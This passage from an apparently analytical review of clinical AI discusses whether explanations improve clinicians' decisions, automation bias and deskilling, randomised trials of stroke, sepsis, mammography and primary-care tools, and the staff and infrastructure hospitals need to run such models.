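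Blackman and Veerapen reply that informed consent has never required a full account of causes. Doctors sometimes diagnose a disease by ruling out everything else, or tell patients that the cause is unknown, and patients can still consent to treatment. This argument works well for diagnosis but is less convincing in the breast cancer example, because the woman wants reasons to choose one operation over another, and a surgeon recommending one would normally give them. The surgeon could base those reasons on trials and on the features of her tumour. But if the only argument for the operation is the model's output, she has good reason to ask for a second opinion.

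Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, list questions that patients are likely to ask, such as "What alternatives did you consider?" and "Why did you follow / not follow that advice?" (This is Søren Holm, not the Sune Holm of the breast cancer example.) Patients may want to know how certain a diagnosis is, why it differs from what they expected, or whether something went wrong.

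Current explanation methods address few of these questions. They mostly show which inputs influenced the prediction, whereas a surprised patient wants to know why the diagnosis is one disease and not another. The doctor then simplifies the explanation, which already simplifies the model. A patient who suspects a mistake may need a way to contest the result more than an explanation of it. Ploug and Holm based their list on their own analysis, not a survey, and they expect that many patients won't ask for an explanation.

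Babic and colleagues make an exception for rationing. If a model's estimates of kidney damage decide who gets a scarce dialysis machine, they would use a readable model even if it were less accurate, because people should be able to see the rules in advance. *“Just” accuracy?* also argues that procedural fairness requires explainability when AI helps allocate medical resources. A readable model works better here than a heat map or a list of important inputs, because a patient denied dialysis needs to know the actual rule.

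### Appropriate reliance

Experiments are needed to determine whether explanations help clinicians judge individual predictions. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice.

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Neglect of good advice |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance, often due to automation bias | Appropriate rejection |

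Trust is different. A clinician who trusts a model completely will follow all its advice, right or wrong. For a yes-or-no decision, the clinician's accuracy depends on how often the advice is right (q) and how often the clinician follows right and wrong advice:

accuracy = q × (share of right advice followed) + (1 − q) × (1 − share of wrong advice followed)

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and doctors follow 80% of its right advice and 40% of its wrong advice. Their accuracy is 64% + 12%, or 76%. Now suppose an explanation makes them trust the model more, so they follow 90% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. Their accuracy rises to 82%, although they are no better at telling right advice from wrong. If the model were right only 30% of the time, the same increase in trust would lower their accuracy from 66% to 62%.

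If a model is usually right, an explanation can look useful in an experiment even when it only makes clinicians more likely to follow the model's advice. A convincing test has to include wrong advice and report how often clinicians followed it.

The formula also shows why the most accurate model is not always the best choice. Suppose a black box is right 90% of the time and doctors follow 80% of its correct advice, while a readable model is right 87% of the time and doctors follow 95% of its correct advice. If they follow 40% of the wrong advice from either model, their accuracy is 78% with the black box and 90% with the readable model. These numbers are invented, and a hospital would have to measure the real ones.

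### Deliberately biased models

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) deliberately included wrong advice. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays. The clinicians estimated the likelihood that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

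Each clinician first assessed two cases without AI, then six with it. Three of the six came with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to see a heat map with each prediction. The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%.

| | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
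|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no heat map | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Ordinary model with heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, no heat map | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, heat maps clearly showed that the models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in older patients. A clinician who understood such a map had a good reason to reject the prediction. But clinicians who saw the maps were only 2.3 percentage points more accurate with the biased models than those who did not (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

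This is strong evidence against relying on heat maps to catch a biased model. A benefit of up to seven points is still possible, but that would not fully make up for the 11-point loss. The explanations failed even though they highlighted the fault, which made the conditions unusually favourable. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. The clinicians were not radiologists, who might have noticed sooner that a map highlighted bone.

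### Trust without better decisions

Many studies measure only whether clinicians like an explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight was a survey of 97 clinicians, who gave Grad-CAM heat maps high ratings for trust and understandability. A survey like this cannot show whether the maps improved the clinicians' decisions. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations with no real content produced about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones.

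In another of the eight studies, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and a heat map. The gain from the predictions was statistically significant, but the further gain from the heat map was not.

Two melanoma studies tested a system designed to give explanations like a dermatologist's. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), AI predictions raised clinicians' balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations increased their trust and confidence but did not detectably improve their accuracy further.

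The later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), did find an improvement. The balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations added. Of the 76, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The two results are compatible, because the first study could easily have missed a gain this small.

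The best result for image explanations comes from an experiment that Hatherley and colleagues cite, in which radiologists looking for lung lesions on X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with predictions alone. Experts with explanations were more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones, so the explanations did not simply make them more compliant.

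Adding explanations to a reasonably good image model seems to improve clinicians' accuracy by zero to about five percentage points. This gain may be worthwhile if the explanations are easy to produce, but it is usually smaller than the gain from the prediction itself. An increase in clinicians' confidence is harder to justify when their accuracy has not improved.

An alternative is to show the model's confidence, which was a better guide to false alarms than heat maps in Chapagai and colleagues' tests. But clinicians can misread signs of uncertainty too, as some seem to have done in Jabbour and colleagues' later experiment on withheld predictions.

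### Written reasoning for radiologists

Language models can give explanations in words, which clinicians can check more easily than a heat map. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, with its errors left in. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases with CT or MRI images and typed in an answer for each.

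The ranges in the table are for outputs with right and wrong explanations.

| | Bare diagnosis | List of five diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's (first) diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI (percentage points) | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Followed right diagnoses | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed wrong diagnoses | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

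Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Radiologists followed more of GPT-4's correct diagnoses with the reasoning than with the bare diagnosis, but they followed wrong ones about equally often. This comparison therefore does not support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify GPT-4's errors, although the reasoning clearly did better than the list.

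Radiologists also followed GPT-4's correct diagnoses about as often when its reasoning was wrong (94% of the time) as when its reasoning was right (91%). If they had been checking the steps carefully, wrong reasoning should have made them more doubtful.

Part of the benefit came from GPT-4 getting one more of the 20 cases right when it wrote out its reasoning. Radiologists followed roughly nine in ten correct diagnoses, so that extra case alone could explain up to about 4.5 of the 7.2 percentage points between the reasoning group and the bare diagnosis group. The reasoning group was still ahead when the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. When they kept only cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning. That check used fewer cases and left out those where AI support made the most difference, so it does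 not rule out a benefit.

The list of five diagnoses did badly, which is surprising because doctors routinely make such lists to avoid settling on an answer too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so radiologists stop considering anything else. GPT-4 also got partly different cases wrong in each format, so the list may have been wrong in cases where the wrong answer was more tempting.

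Some explanations help some clinicians with some tasks, but these experiments do not support the claim that explanations in general let clinicians judge a single prediction. The results give good reason to test an explanation before using it, but little reason to require one for every model.

### Automation bias and neglect of good advice

Automation bias means following a system's advice when relying on one's own judgement or the evidence would have been better. It often happens because people rely on the advice instead of looking for information themselves. The 11-point drop with biased models is an example, since the same clinicians did better on cases without AI. The mammogram experiments described earlier are another example.

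Hatherley and colleagues cite one study in which explanations sometimes increased automation bias and another in which they reduced over-reliance. Explanations probably help most when they are quicker to check than the case itself. If a language model bases its advice on a potassium level of 6.1, the doctor can look up the result in seconds. If a model highlights part of an X-ray in red, the radiologist has no specific claim to check and has to read the image again.

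Clinicians also fail to follow good advice. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists did not follow 6% to 25% of GPT-4's correct diagnoses, depending on the format. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. In the trial of diagnostic reasoning described earlier, a language model alone also outperformed the doctors who used it.

Reducing one of these errors can easily increase the other. Training that warns clinicians about wrong advice may lead them to reject more right advice too. Babic and colleagues note growing evidence that people accept an algorithm's predictions more readily when they can interact with it, but greater acceptance is an improvement only if the predictions are usually right. The harm from each error also matters. Ignoring a sepsis alert with a PPV of 13% is usually correct, but when the patient does have sepsis, ignoring it can be fatal.

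### Loss of skill

A clinician who relies on AI for a long time may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), which studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible polyps on colonoscopy video. It compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI after its introduction with those from the three months before.

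Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without AI, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The result is worrying because these doctors were experienced endoscopists.

However, this observational study did not randomly assign patients to colonoscopies with or without AI, so those examined without it may have been less likely to have adenomas. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, also rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Critics suggested that the heavier workload might explain some of the drop, since tired doctors may find fewer adenomas.

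Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may have kept their skill but become used to waiting for a highlighted box, and so searched less carefully without the AI. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures. Measuring their performance again after several months without AI would help distinguish lost skill from reduced attention, because habits of attention might recover quickly. Trainees face a different risk, because someone who has always worked with AI may never develop the skill.

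This matters for the argument about responsibility because a doctor usually needs to be able to read a scan to notice that a model has misread it. Hospitals could have clinicians do some cases without AI and track the results. But if the AI finds cancers that doctors miss, some cancers in those cases would go undetected. Clinicians could instead record their own reading before they see the model's output, which would avoid most of that harm but take longer.

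## Trials of effects on care and patients

A trial of effects tests whether patients get better. Experiments with written cases cannot show this, because they measure only how clinicians respond to a model's advice.

### From a correct prediction to a better outcome

A correct prediction helps a patient only if a clinician sees it, believes it and acts on it in time, with a treatment that works. Suppose a model correctly flags 100 patients who are about to deteriorate. Staff see 90% of the alerts, believe 70% of those they see and act on 80% of those they believe. They act in time in 60% of these cases, and the treatment then prevents the event in 25%. The number of events prevented is:

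100 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.25 ≈ 7.6

If clinicians would have treated half of these patients just as early without the alert, the model prevents only about four events. A more sensitive model that correctly flagged 120 patients would prevent less than one more event. If staff acted in time in 90% of cases instead of 60%, about two more events would be prevented.

*Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 trials, some of which tested a single step in this chain. In one, a system identified patients with atrial fibrillation who had a high risk of stroke, but doctors did not start more of them on anticoagulants, the drugs that prevent clots. In another, predictions of which cancer patients were likely to die led oncologists to have more conversations with patients about serious illness. In a third,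 patients who received the result of their AI eye screening immediately were more likely to follow up a referral than those who had to wait for a clinician's reading.

### Why trials randomise hospitals or clinicians

Randomizing individual patients is a poor way to test many alerts. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* describes a trial of software that looks for a blocked large artery on brain scans and sends an alert to the whole care team's phones. A team that received alerts for half of its patients might also become quicker with the other half, which would hide some of the benefit. The researchers instead switched the alerts on at each hospital on a preset date.

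Clinicians can also learn from the software. If a trial assigns patients to care with or without the program, a clinician who has read its advice about one child with a fever may use that advice when treating a child assigned to care without it. A trial can avoid this by assigning clinicians instead of patients.

Randomising groups of patients is called cluster randomisation. It requires more patients, because those who share a hospital or clinician tend to have similar results. The usual correction is:

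design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the average number of patients per cluster, and the ICC (intraclass correlation) measures how similar patients in the same cluster are. With 90 patients per clinician and an ICC of 0.0056, the design effect is 1.5, so 9,000 patients provide only as much information as 6,000 independent ones. With few clusters, chance can also easily put the better hospitals in one group.

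### What before-and-after studies cannot rule out

A cheaper design compares patients before and after a hospital starts using the model. Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-based decision support software*, studied a British hospital that introduced stroke software on March 1, 2020. Transfers to a specialist centre became faster. But the covid-19 pandemic reached Britain's hospitals that month and changed who came in and how busy staff were, so the comparison cannot separate the software's effect from the pandemic's.

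*Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* found that stroke teams across a region worked faster after they got an AI tool, but patients' outcomes did not measurably improve. The researchers say that the region introduced no other changes during the study, which makes it more likely that the tool saved the time, although treatment times might have been falling anyway.

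The best-known result for sepsis comes from COMPOSER, a deep learning model used in two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health. Boussina and colleagues (2024) studied 6,217 patients with sepsis and found that in-hospital mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected after the alerts began, a relative reduction of 17%. The share of patients who received the full set of recommended treatments was 5 percentage points higher. The improvement in both treatment and survival is encouraging because the alert was supposed to save lives through earlier treatment.

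However, the study measured deaths among patients with sepsis, and an alert can change who is in that group. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sepsis patients die. A new alert then prompts staff to order cultures and antibiotics for 150 mildly ill patients who would not otherwise have met the definition of sepsis, and two of them die. The death rate falls from 10% to 8.9% (102 of 1,150), although the alert has saved nobody. Counting deaths among all emergency patients would avoid this problem, but any real benefit would be much harder to detect in such a large group.

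At RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey, Nahass and colleagues studied alerts that a deterioration model sent directly to the rapid response team, the staff who come to the bedside when a patient suddenly gets worse. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) reports fewer inpatient deaths and more calls to the team. A benefit is plausible because the team's response no longer depends on a busy nurse noticing the alert and calling for help. But the finding is an association, and other changes at the hospitals could have contributed. Even if the extra visits saved lives, a simpler score that triggered as many visits might have worked as well.

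### GOLDEN BRIDGE II

The strongest evidence that decision support can improve patients' health comes from a trial of stroke care in China. In *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality*, Zhang, Ding and Jing (2026) randomly assigned 38 hospitals to use a decision support system and 39 to provide usual care. The hospitals enrolled 21,603 patients within seven days of an ischaemic stroke, which is caused by a blocked artery. The main outcome was a new vascular event (another stroke, a heart attack or death from vascular disease) within three months.

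| | With the system | Usual care | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New vascular event within 3 months | 2.9% | 3.9% | 0.74 (0.58 to 0.93) |
| New vascular event within 12 months | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.73 (0.56 to 0.95) |
| Recommended care steps delivered | 91.4% | 89.8% | 1.21 (1.17 to 1.26) |

The ratios for vascular events are hazard ratios, so 0.74 means events occurred at about three-quarters of the rate in the comparison group. The ratio for care steps is an odds ratio. If the whole difference at three months is due to the system, it prevented one event for every 95 patients. Serious bleeding, a common side effect of drugs that prevent strokes, did not differ significantly between the groups.

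Only part of the system was deep learning. A copy of the trial's registration at Syfrah (2020) lists four functions: finding the stroke on an MRI scan, classifying its type and mechanism, giving alerts and guidelines for early treatment, and recommending ways to prevent another stroke. *Infarct volume versus NIHSS score for ischemic and bleeding risk stratification* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, used a convolutional network to measure the damaged area on scans from the trial's patients, so the system's image analysis was probably a deep network too. The treatment recommendations came from guidelines, which do not need a deep network. Because the trial tested the whole system, it cannot show how much the network contributed.

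The improvement in care also looks too small to explain the reduction in events. Each patient qualified for about 7.6 recommended steps, such as receiving a particular drug at discharge. A rise of 1.6 percentage points is about one extra step for every eight patients, or 12 for each event prevented. About 1 in 25 patients in the usual-care group had an event within three months, so even if each extra step removed an average patient's entire risk, preventing one event would take about 25 extra steps.

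The extra steps may have gone mainly to patients at unusually high risk. The system may also have improved care in ways that the measures did not capture, for example by helping doctors find the cause of the stroke and choose the right drug. NeuroNews' *AI-based decision support system helps improve post-stroke vascular outcomes at three months* reports that the investigators acknowledge that differences in care between hospitals, and in care after discharge, may also have affected the results.

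Disability and deaths from any cause did not differ significantly. In early figures from a 2024 conference, reported by NeurologyLive, 11.8% of patients with the system and 9.6% of those with usual care were dead or at least moderately disabled at three months (odds ratio 1.24, 95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.59). The lack of improvement is not surprising, because disability depends largely on the damage from the first stroke, which the system mostly could not undo. But the figures lean toward harm, and the difference of 2.2 percentage points is larger than the reduction in vascular events. The difference could be due to chance, or the hospitals with the system may have had patients with more severe strokes.

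The team had earlier announced a reduction in deaths. NeuroNews' *AI-based clinical decision support system reduces new vascular events and mortality* (2025) reports death rates at six months of 2.0% with the system and 2.3% without it (p = 0.007). Treating all the patients as independent gives almost exactly this p-value. The published confidence interval for vascular events is about 1.6 times as wide as that approach would give, presumably because the final analysis accounted for clustering. The same correction is probably much of the reason the difference in deaths was no longer significant.

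Staff knew which group their hospital was in, but outcome assessors did not. Neurologists at the hospitals with the system also spent two weeks using it intensively before enrolment, which might have improved their care by itself. The researchers recommend the system particularly for regions with few resources, according to BMJ Group's *Offers a more efficient and scalable method for improving stroke care*. But the registration excluded rural hospitals and those with fewer than 20 suspected strokes a month, so the benefit there is unknown.

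### A language-model assistant in Kenya

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), tested an assistant based on GPT-4o at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, provide much of the care there. The assistant read what the officer typed into the record and responded without being asked. It showed green for no concerns, yellow for minor ones and red for serious ones, with suggestions the officer could accept or ignore.

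The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers and analysed 9,347 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, and errors such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Doctors judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the assistant (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, however, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the assistant. The reversal is possible because officers in the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the assistant and 401 without it, while another contributed 90 and 585. An invented example shows how this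 can change the direction of the result:

| Treatment failures | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 6 of 600 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 31 of 1,200 (2.6%) | 22 of 1,000 (2.2%) |

The failure rate is lower with the assistant in each clinic but higher overall, because most of the assistant's patients come from the clinic where failures are common. The adjusted figure is therefore better, but it is still compatible with no effect. Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. They planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it was too small to confirm a reduction of a quarter.

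The assistant improved the records. Reviewers rated 2,000 consultations, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 70% higher with the assistant. The reviewers did not know who had used it, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. But officers could copy the assistant's text into the record, so a better note does not always mean that the officer made a better decision.

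The assistant made little measurable difference to what officers did. With the assistant, they prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a fever, compared with 79% without it. The diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure and malnutrition did not differ significantly either. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the language model cost, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

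Officers often did not fully follow the assistant's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of cases. Officers followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the officer's response was justified in 28% of cases. A more accurate language model would not necessarily lead officers to follow its advice more often.

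Better decisions might also have little effect on patients like these. Denniston, one of the researchers, points out that many people in primary care have illnesses that get better without much treatment. The clinics already had regular audits and feedback, which left less room for improvement.

Seventeen patients without the assistant and 14 with it died or went to hospital, and the reviewers did not attribute any of these events to the assistant. This is reassuring about common harms but is weak evidence about rare ones. About 4% of the reviewed red alerts contained advice that the experts considered at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

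### Trials of ECG alerts and mammography

A trial of 15,965 patients in Taiwan tested a deep network that estimates a patient's risk of death from an ECG and alerts the doctor if the risk is high. Lin and colleagues reported in 2024 that 3.6% of patients in the alert group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% in the control group (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). The interval only just excludes no effect, so the result needs repeating. The reduction in deaths was concentrated in patients with high-risk ECGs, as one would expect if the alerts caused it.

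The Swedish MASAI trial randomised about 106,000 women having a screening mammogram to one of two reading procedures. Individual randomisation was practical because radiologists read the images after the woman has left. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, a deep learning system scored the images and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, and usually only the images with the highest scores went to two radiologists.

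Earlier results from this breast screening trial showed that the AI procedure found more cancers and reduced the number of readings by 44%. Finding more cancers is not necessarily good, because some would never have caused harm. Gommers and colleagues therefore reported in 2026 on interval cancers, which women discover between screenings and which are often aggressive. Women screened with AI had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 per 1,000 for those screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's aim of showing that AI was not meaningfully worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The trial has not shown that fewer women die of breast cancer, but it supports using AI to save radiologists' time.

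### Early warning scores in high-risk patients

Yesil (2026), in *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients*, reported in November that complex models for predicting death on hospital wards are worthwhile only for patients who are already unstable. The underlying study, released as the preprint *Complex models, marginal benefits* and later published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, was a comparison of predictions on stored records from 15 Danish hospitals, not a trial. It therefore measured how many patients each method would have identified, but not how many it would have helped.

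The complex model was a tree ensemble that used vital signs, laboratory results and medical history. The researchers compared it with the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a points system based mainly on vital signs. In the preprint, the AUROC for death within 24 hours was 0.932 for the tree ensemble and 0.902 for NEWS. At the most favourable threshold, the tree ensemble's net benefit was higher by 1.8 correct identifications per 10,000 patients. In the published version, the gain was 1.9 per 10,000 overall, 0.9 among patients with a low NEWS and 78.1 among those with a high one.

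The high-risk group gains more per patient but may not account for most of the total gain. If 1 patient in 100 has a high NEWS, a gain of 78.1 per 10,000 of these patients is about 0.8 per 10,000 of all patients. Staff are likely to be watching high-risk patients closely already, so a more accurate score may tell them little. A trial could reasonably start with this group because it would need fewer patients, but the Danish data cannot show that using the model in this group saves lives.

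### The overall record

Han and colleagues reviewed 86 trials, of which 70 (81%) had a favourable main result. AI led to a significant improvement in 65 of these and was not meaningfully worse than the alternative in the other five. Because 59 of the 86 trials involved deep learning for medical images or video, this evidence is more relevant to deep learning than most of the evidence on sepsis alerts.

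| Main outcome | Trials | Favourable result |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic yield or performance | 46 | 35 |
| Care management | 18 | 17 |
| Patients' behaviour and symptoms | 15 | 12 |
| Clinical decisions | 7 | 6 |

More than half of the trials measured diagnostic yield or performance, such as how many polyps a doctor found during a colonoscopy. Finding a polyp benefits the patient only if removing it prevents a cancer. The diagnostic trials were no more likely to succeed than the others, so easy diagnostic targets do not explain the high success rate. But many of the other outcomes were also intermediate, such as how long a patient's blood sugar stayed within the target range.

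Publication bias probably inflates the 81%, because researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing trials. The median trial had 359 patients, and 54 of the 86 were single-centre trials. Gastroenterology accounted for 37 of the 86 trials, and four groups ran 24 of those. AI did not reliably save time. Among the 52 trials that measured time, work became faster in 18, slower in 13 and did not change significantly in 21.

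Results are less impressive for intensive care patients. Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, found ten randomised trials with about 100,000 patients in total. Five tested AI and the rest tested other decision support. Eight improved some part of care, such as how early staff recognised deterioration, but only two reported fewer deaths. Many intensive care patients die of conditions that no alert can reverse, so a small effect on deaths is hard to detect even in large trials.

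Abulibdeh and colleagues found no registered trial for the great majority of AI devices authorised in the United States, so the favourable results in Han and colleagues' review are weak evidence about a typical device on the market.

### Whether outcome trials are too slow for software

Some developers and hospitals object that software changes faster than anyone can test its effect on patients. GOLDEN BRIDGE II enrolled its first patient in January 2021 and published its results in March 2026. The Kenyan trial enrolled all its patients in 12 weeks, but newer language models had surpassed GPT-4o by the time the paper appeared. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark at one point in time rather than a lasting estimate of what such tools can do.

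Size is an equally serious obstacle. The number of patients needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the event rates without and with the model. The constant 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive. The totals below cover both groups and include the Kenyan trial's design effect of 1.5, but they don't allow for patients lost to follow-up.

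| Outcome in primary care | Without the model | With it | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure, reduced by half | 2% | 1% | 7,000 |
| Treatment failure, reduced by a quarter | 2% | 1.5% | 32,000 |
| Death or hospital admission, reduced by a quarter | 0.4% | 0.3% | 164,000 |

Requiring the largest of these trials for every version of every product would keep nearly all products out of use, including some that help. Many tools also don't need such a large trial. If good trials have already shown that a drug prevents strokes, a developer may only need to show that the model gets the drug to more of the patients who should have it, without giving it to many who shouldn't. A trial of this needs far fewer patients, because prescriptions are much more common than strokes.

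An intermediate result is a poor substitute for patient health when the link between the two is uncertain. In Kenya, better notes did not detectably reduce treatment failures. Finding more cancers on mammograms could mean earlier treatment or more unnecessary treatment, so the MASAI researchers waited for the data on interval cancers.

A trial keeps some of its value after the model is updated. Much of what it tests is how staff work with the software, such as who gets the alert and what they do next, and this can stay the same when the model changes. A developer could run one large trial, then check each update with a silent trial and a smaller study of how clinicians respond. The developer would need a new trial if an update changed the treatment patients receive or who acts on the alert.

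A trial is most justified when a model could lead doctors to withhold treatment, or when its alerts take up a lot of staff time. A tool that only moves urgent scans up a radiologist's list is less risky, though it can still delay other patients. In either case, a hospital that plans to introduce an alert one ward at a time can randomize the order of the wards. This takes little extra effort and produces much better evidence than comparing one year with the next.

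## What a hospital needs to run a model

A hospital that adopts a model after a successful trial has to reproduce the conditions that made it work. It needs live data, computers, a way to fit the output into the working day, staff to answer alerts, people who can test the model locally, and money for all of this. Computers are often the easiest part. Duke University Hospital ran its deep learning model, Sepsis Watch, on ordinary hardware, and *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* reports that staff time was the largest resource needed.

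### From the database to the nurse's screen

Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, describe how data from the two San Diego emergency departments reach COMPOSER and come back as alerts:

1. The hospital's systems send a message whenever a patient arrives, moves or leaves. A cloud platform uses these messages to keep track of who is in the department.
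2. Every hour, the platform requests each patient's vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and other inputs, using a standard format for exchanging health data.
3. The network estimates the risk of sepsis in the next four hours. If a patient's data are too unlike the training data, it labels the case "indeterminate" instead.
4. The platform writes the score and the inputs that contributed most to it into the patient's record.
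5. If the score is above the threshold, an alert appears when a nurse opens the patient's chart. The nurse can answer that there is no suspected infection, that treatment is already under way, or that they will notify the doctor immediately.

A failure at any step can stop the warning. The data can be an hour old, and a nurse who doesn't open the chart won't see the alert. No alert appears once staff have started the standard sepsis treatment, which avoids repeating what they already know.

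COMPOSER produced about 235 alerts a month, and the two departments treated about 240 patients with sepsis a month. In earlier tests, its positive predictive value (the share of alerts that were correct) was 20%. If that held in live use, about 47 alerts a month were for patients with sepsis, or about one for every five patients with sepsis. The team began exploring the project two to three years before launch.

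A model that predicts further ahead can run on a simpler schedule. In *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction*, Selder, Witteman and colleagues (2026) describe a gradient-boosted tree model they built for heart clinics in Amsterdam. It estimates the risk that a patient will die or have an unplanned cardiac admission within two years, so that doctors can eventually see low-risk patients less often. The hospital copies data from the live record into a reporting database and then into a data warehouse. At six each morning, a program calculates the inputs for that day's patients and sends them to a separate computing cluster. The risks come back as an extra column in the clinic's appointment list, but for now only researchers can see them.

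The Amsterdam team left out free-text reports because including them would have made the live system much more complicated. An important measurement, the ejection fraction (the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat), was also hard to get. It was often in PDF reports, and the researchers had no value for 83% of visits.

### Staff time and money

Duke's staff spent about 8,000 hours on Sepsis Watch, roughly four years of full-time work for one person. That excludes the many students and trainees who helped. At an assumed $75 an hour, the staff time would cost $600,000. Duke had estimated that an earlier project to put a linear regression into use cost $220,000. Sepsis Watch also included a custom application and a new workflow for nurses, so the difference in cost isn't due to deep learning alone.

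Rapid response nurses had rarely worked with the emergency doctors they would now have to phone, so the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building these relationships in the month before the launch. After the launch, the team found that calls to the nurse in charge of incoming patients did not reliably get treatment started, so the rapid response nurses began calling the patient's own nurse.

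The team also accepted a slightly worse model to save engineering work. The first live version left out the original design's statistical method for estimating vital signs and laboratory values between measurements, with little loss of performance. Over six months the system was available 99.34% of the time, which implies about 29 hours of downtime. Staff need to know when a system is down, because otherwise they may take a lack of alerts as a sign that patients are well.

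Later projects can reuse much of this infrastructure. Duke launched five more machine learning projects within about six months of Sepsis Watch. Yan and colleagues describe a database at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto with 18 standard tables that serve many models as well as ordinary reporting. Creating it took a lot of time and money, but each new model needs less preparation. A hospital that wants only one model may find it cheaper to buy one, although it will still have to pay for local testing and for staff to respond to the model's output.

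### An alert budget for one ward

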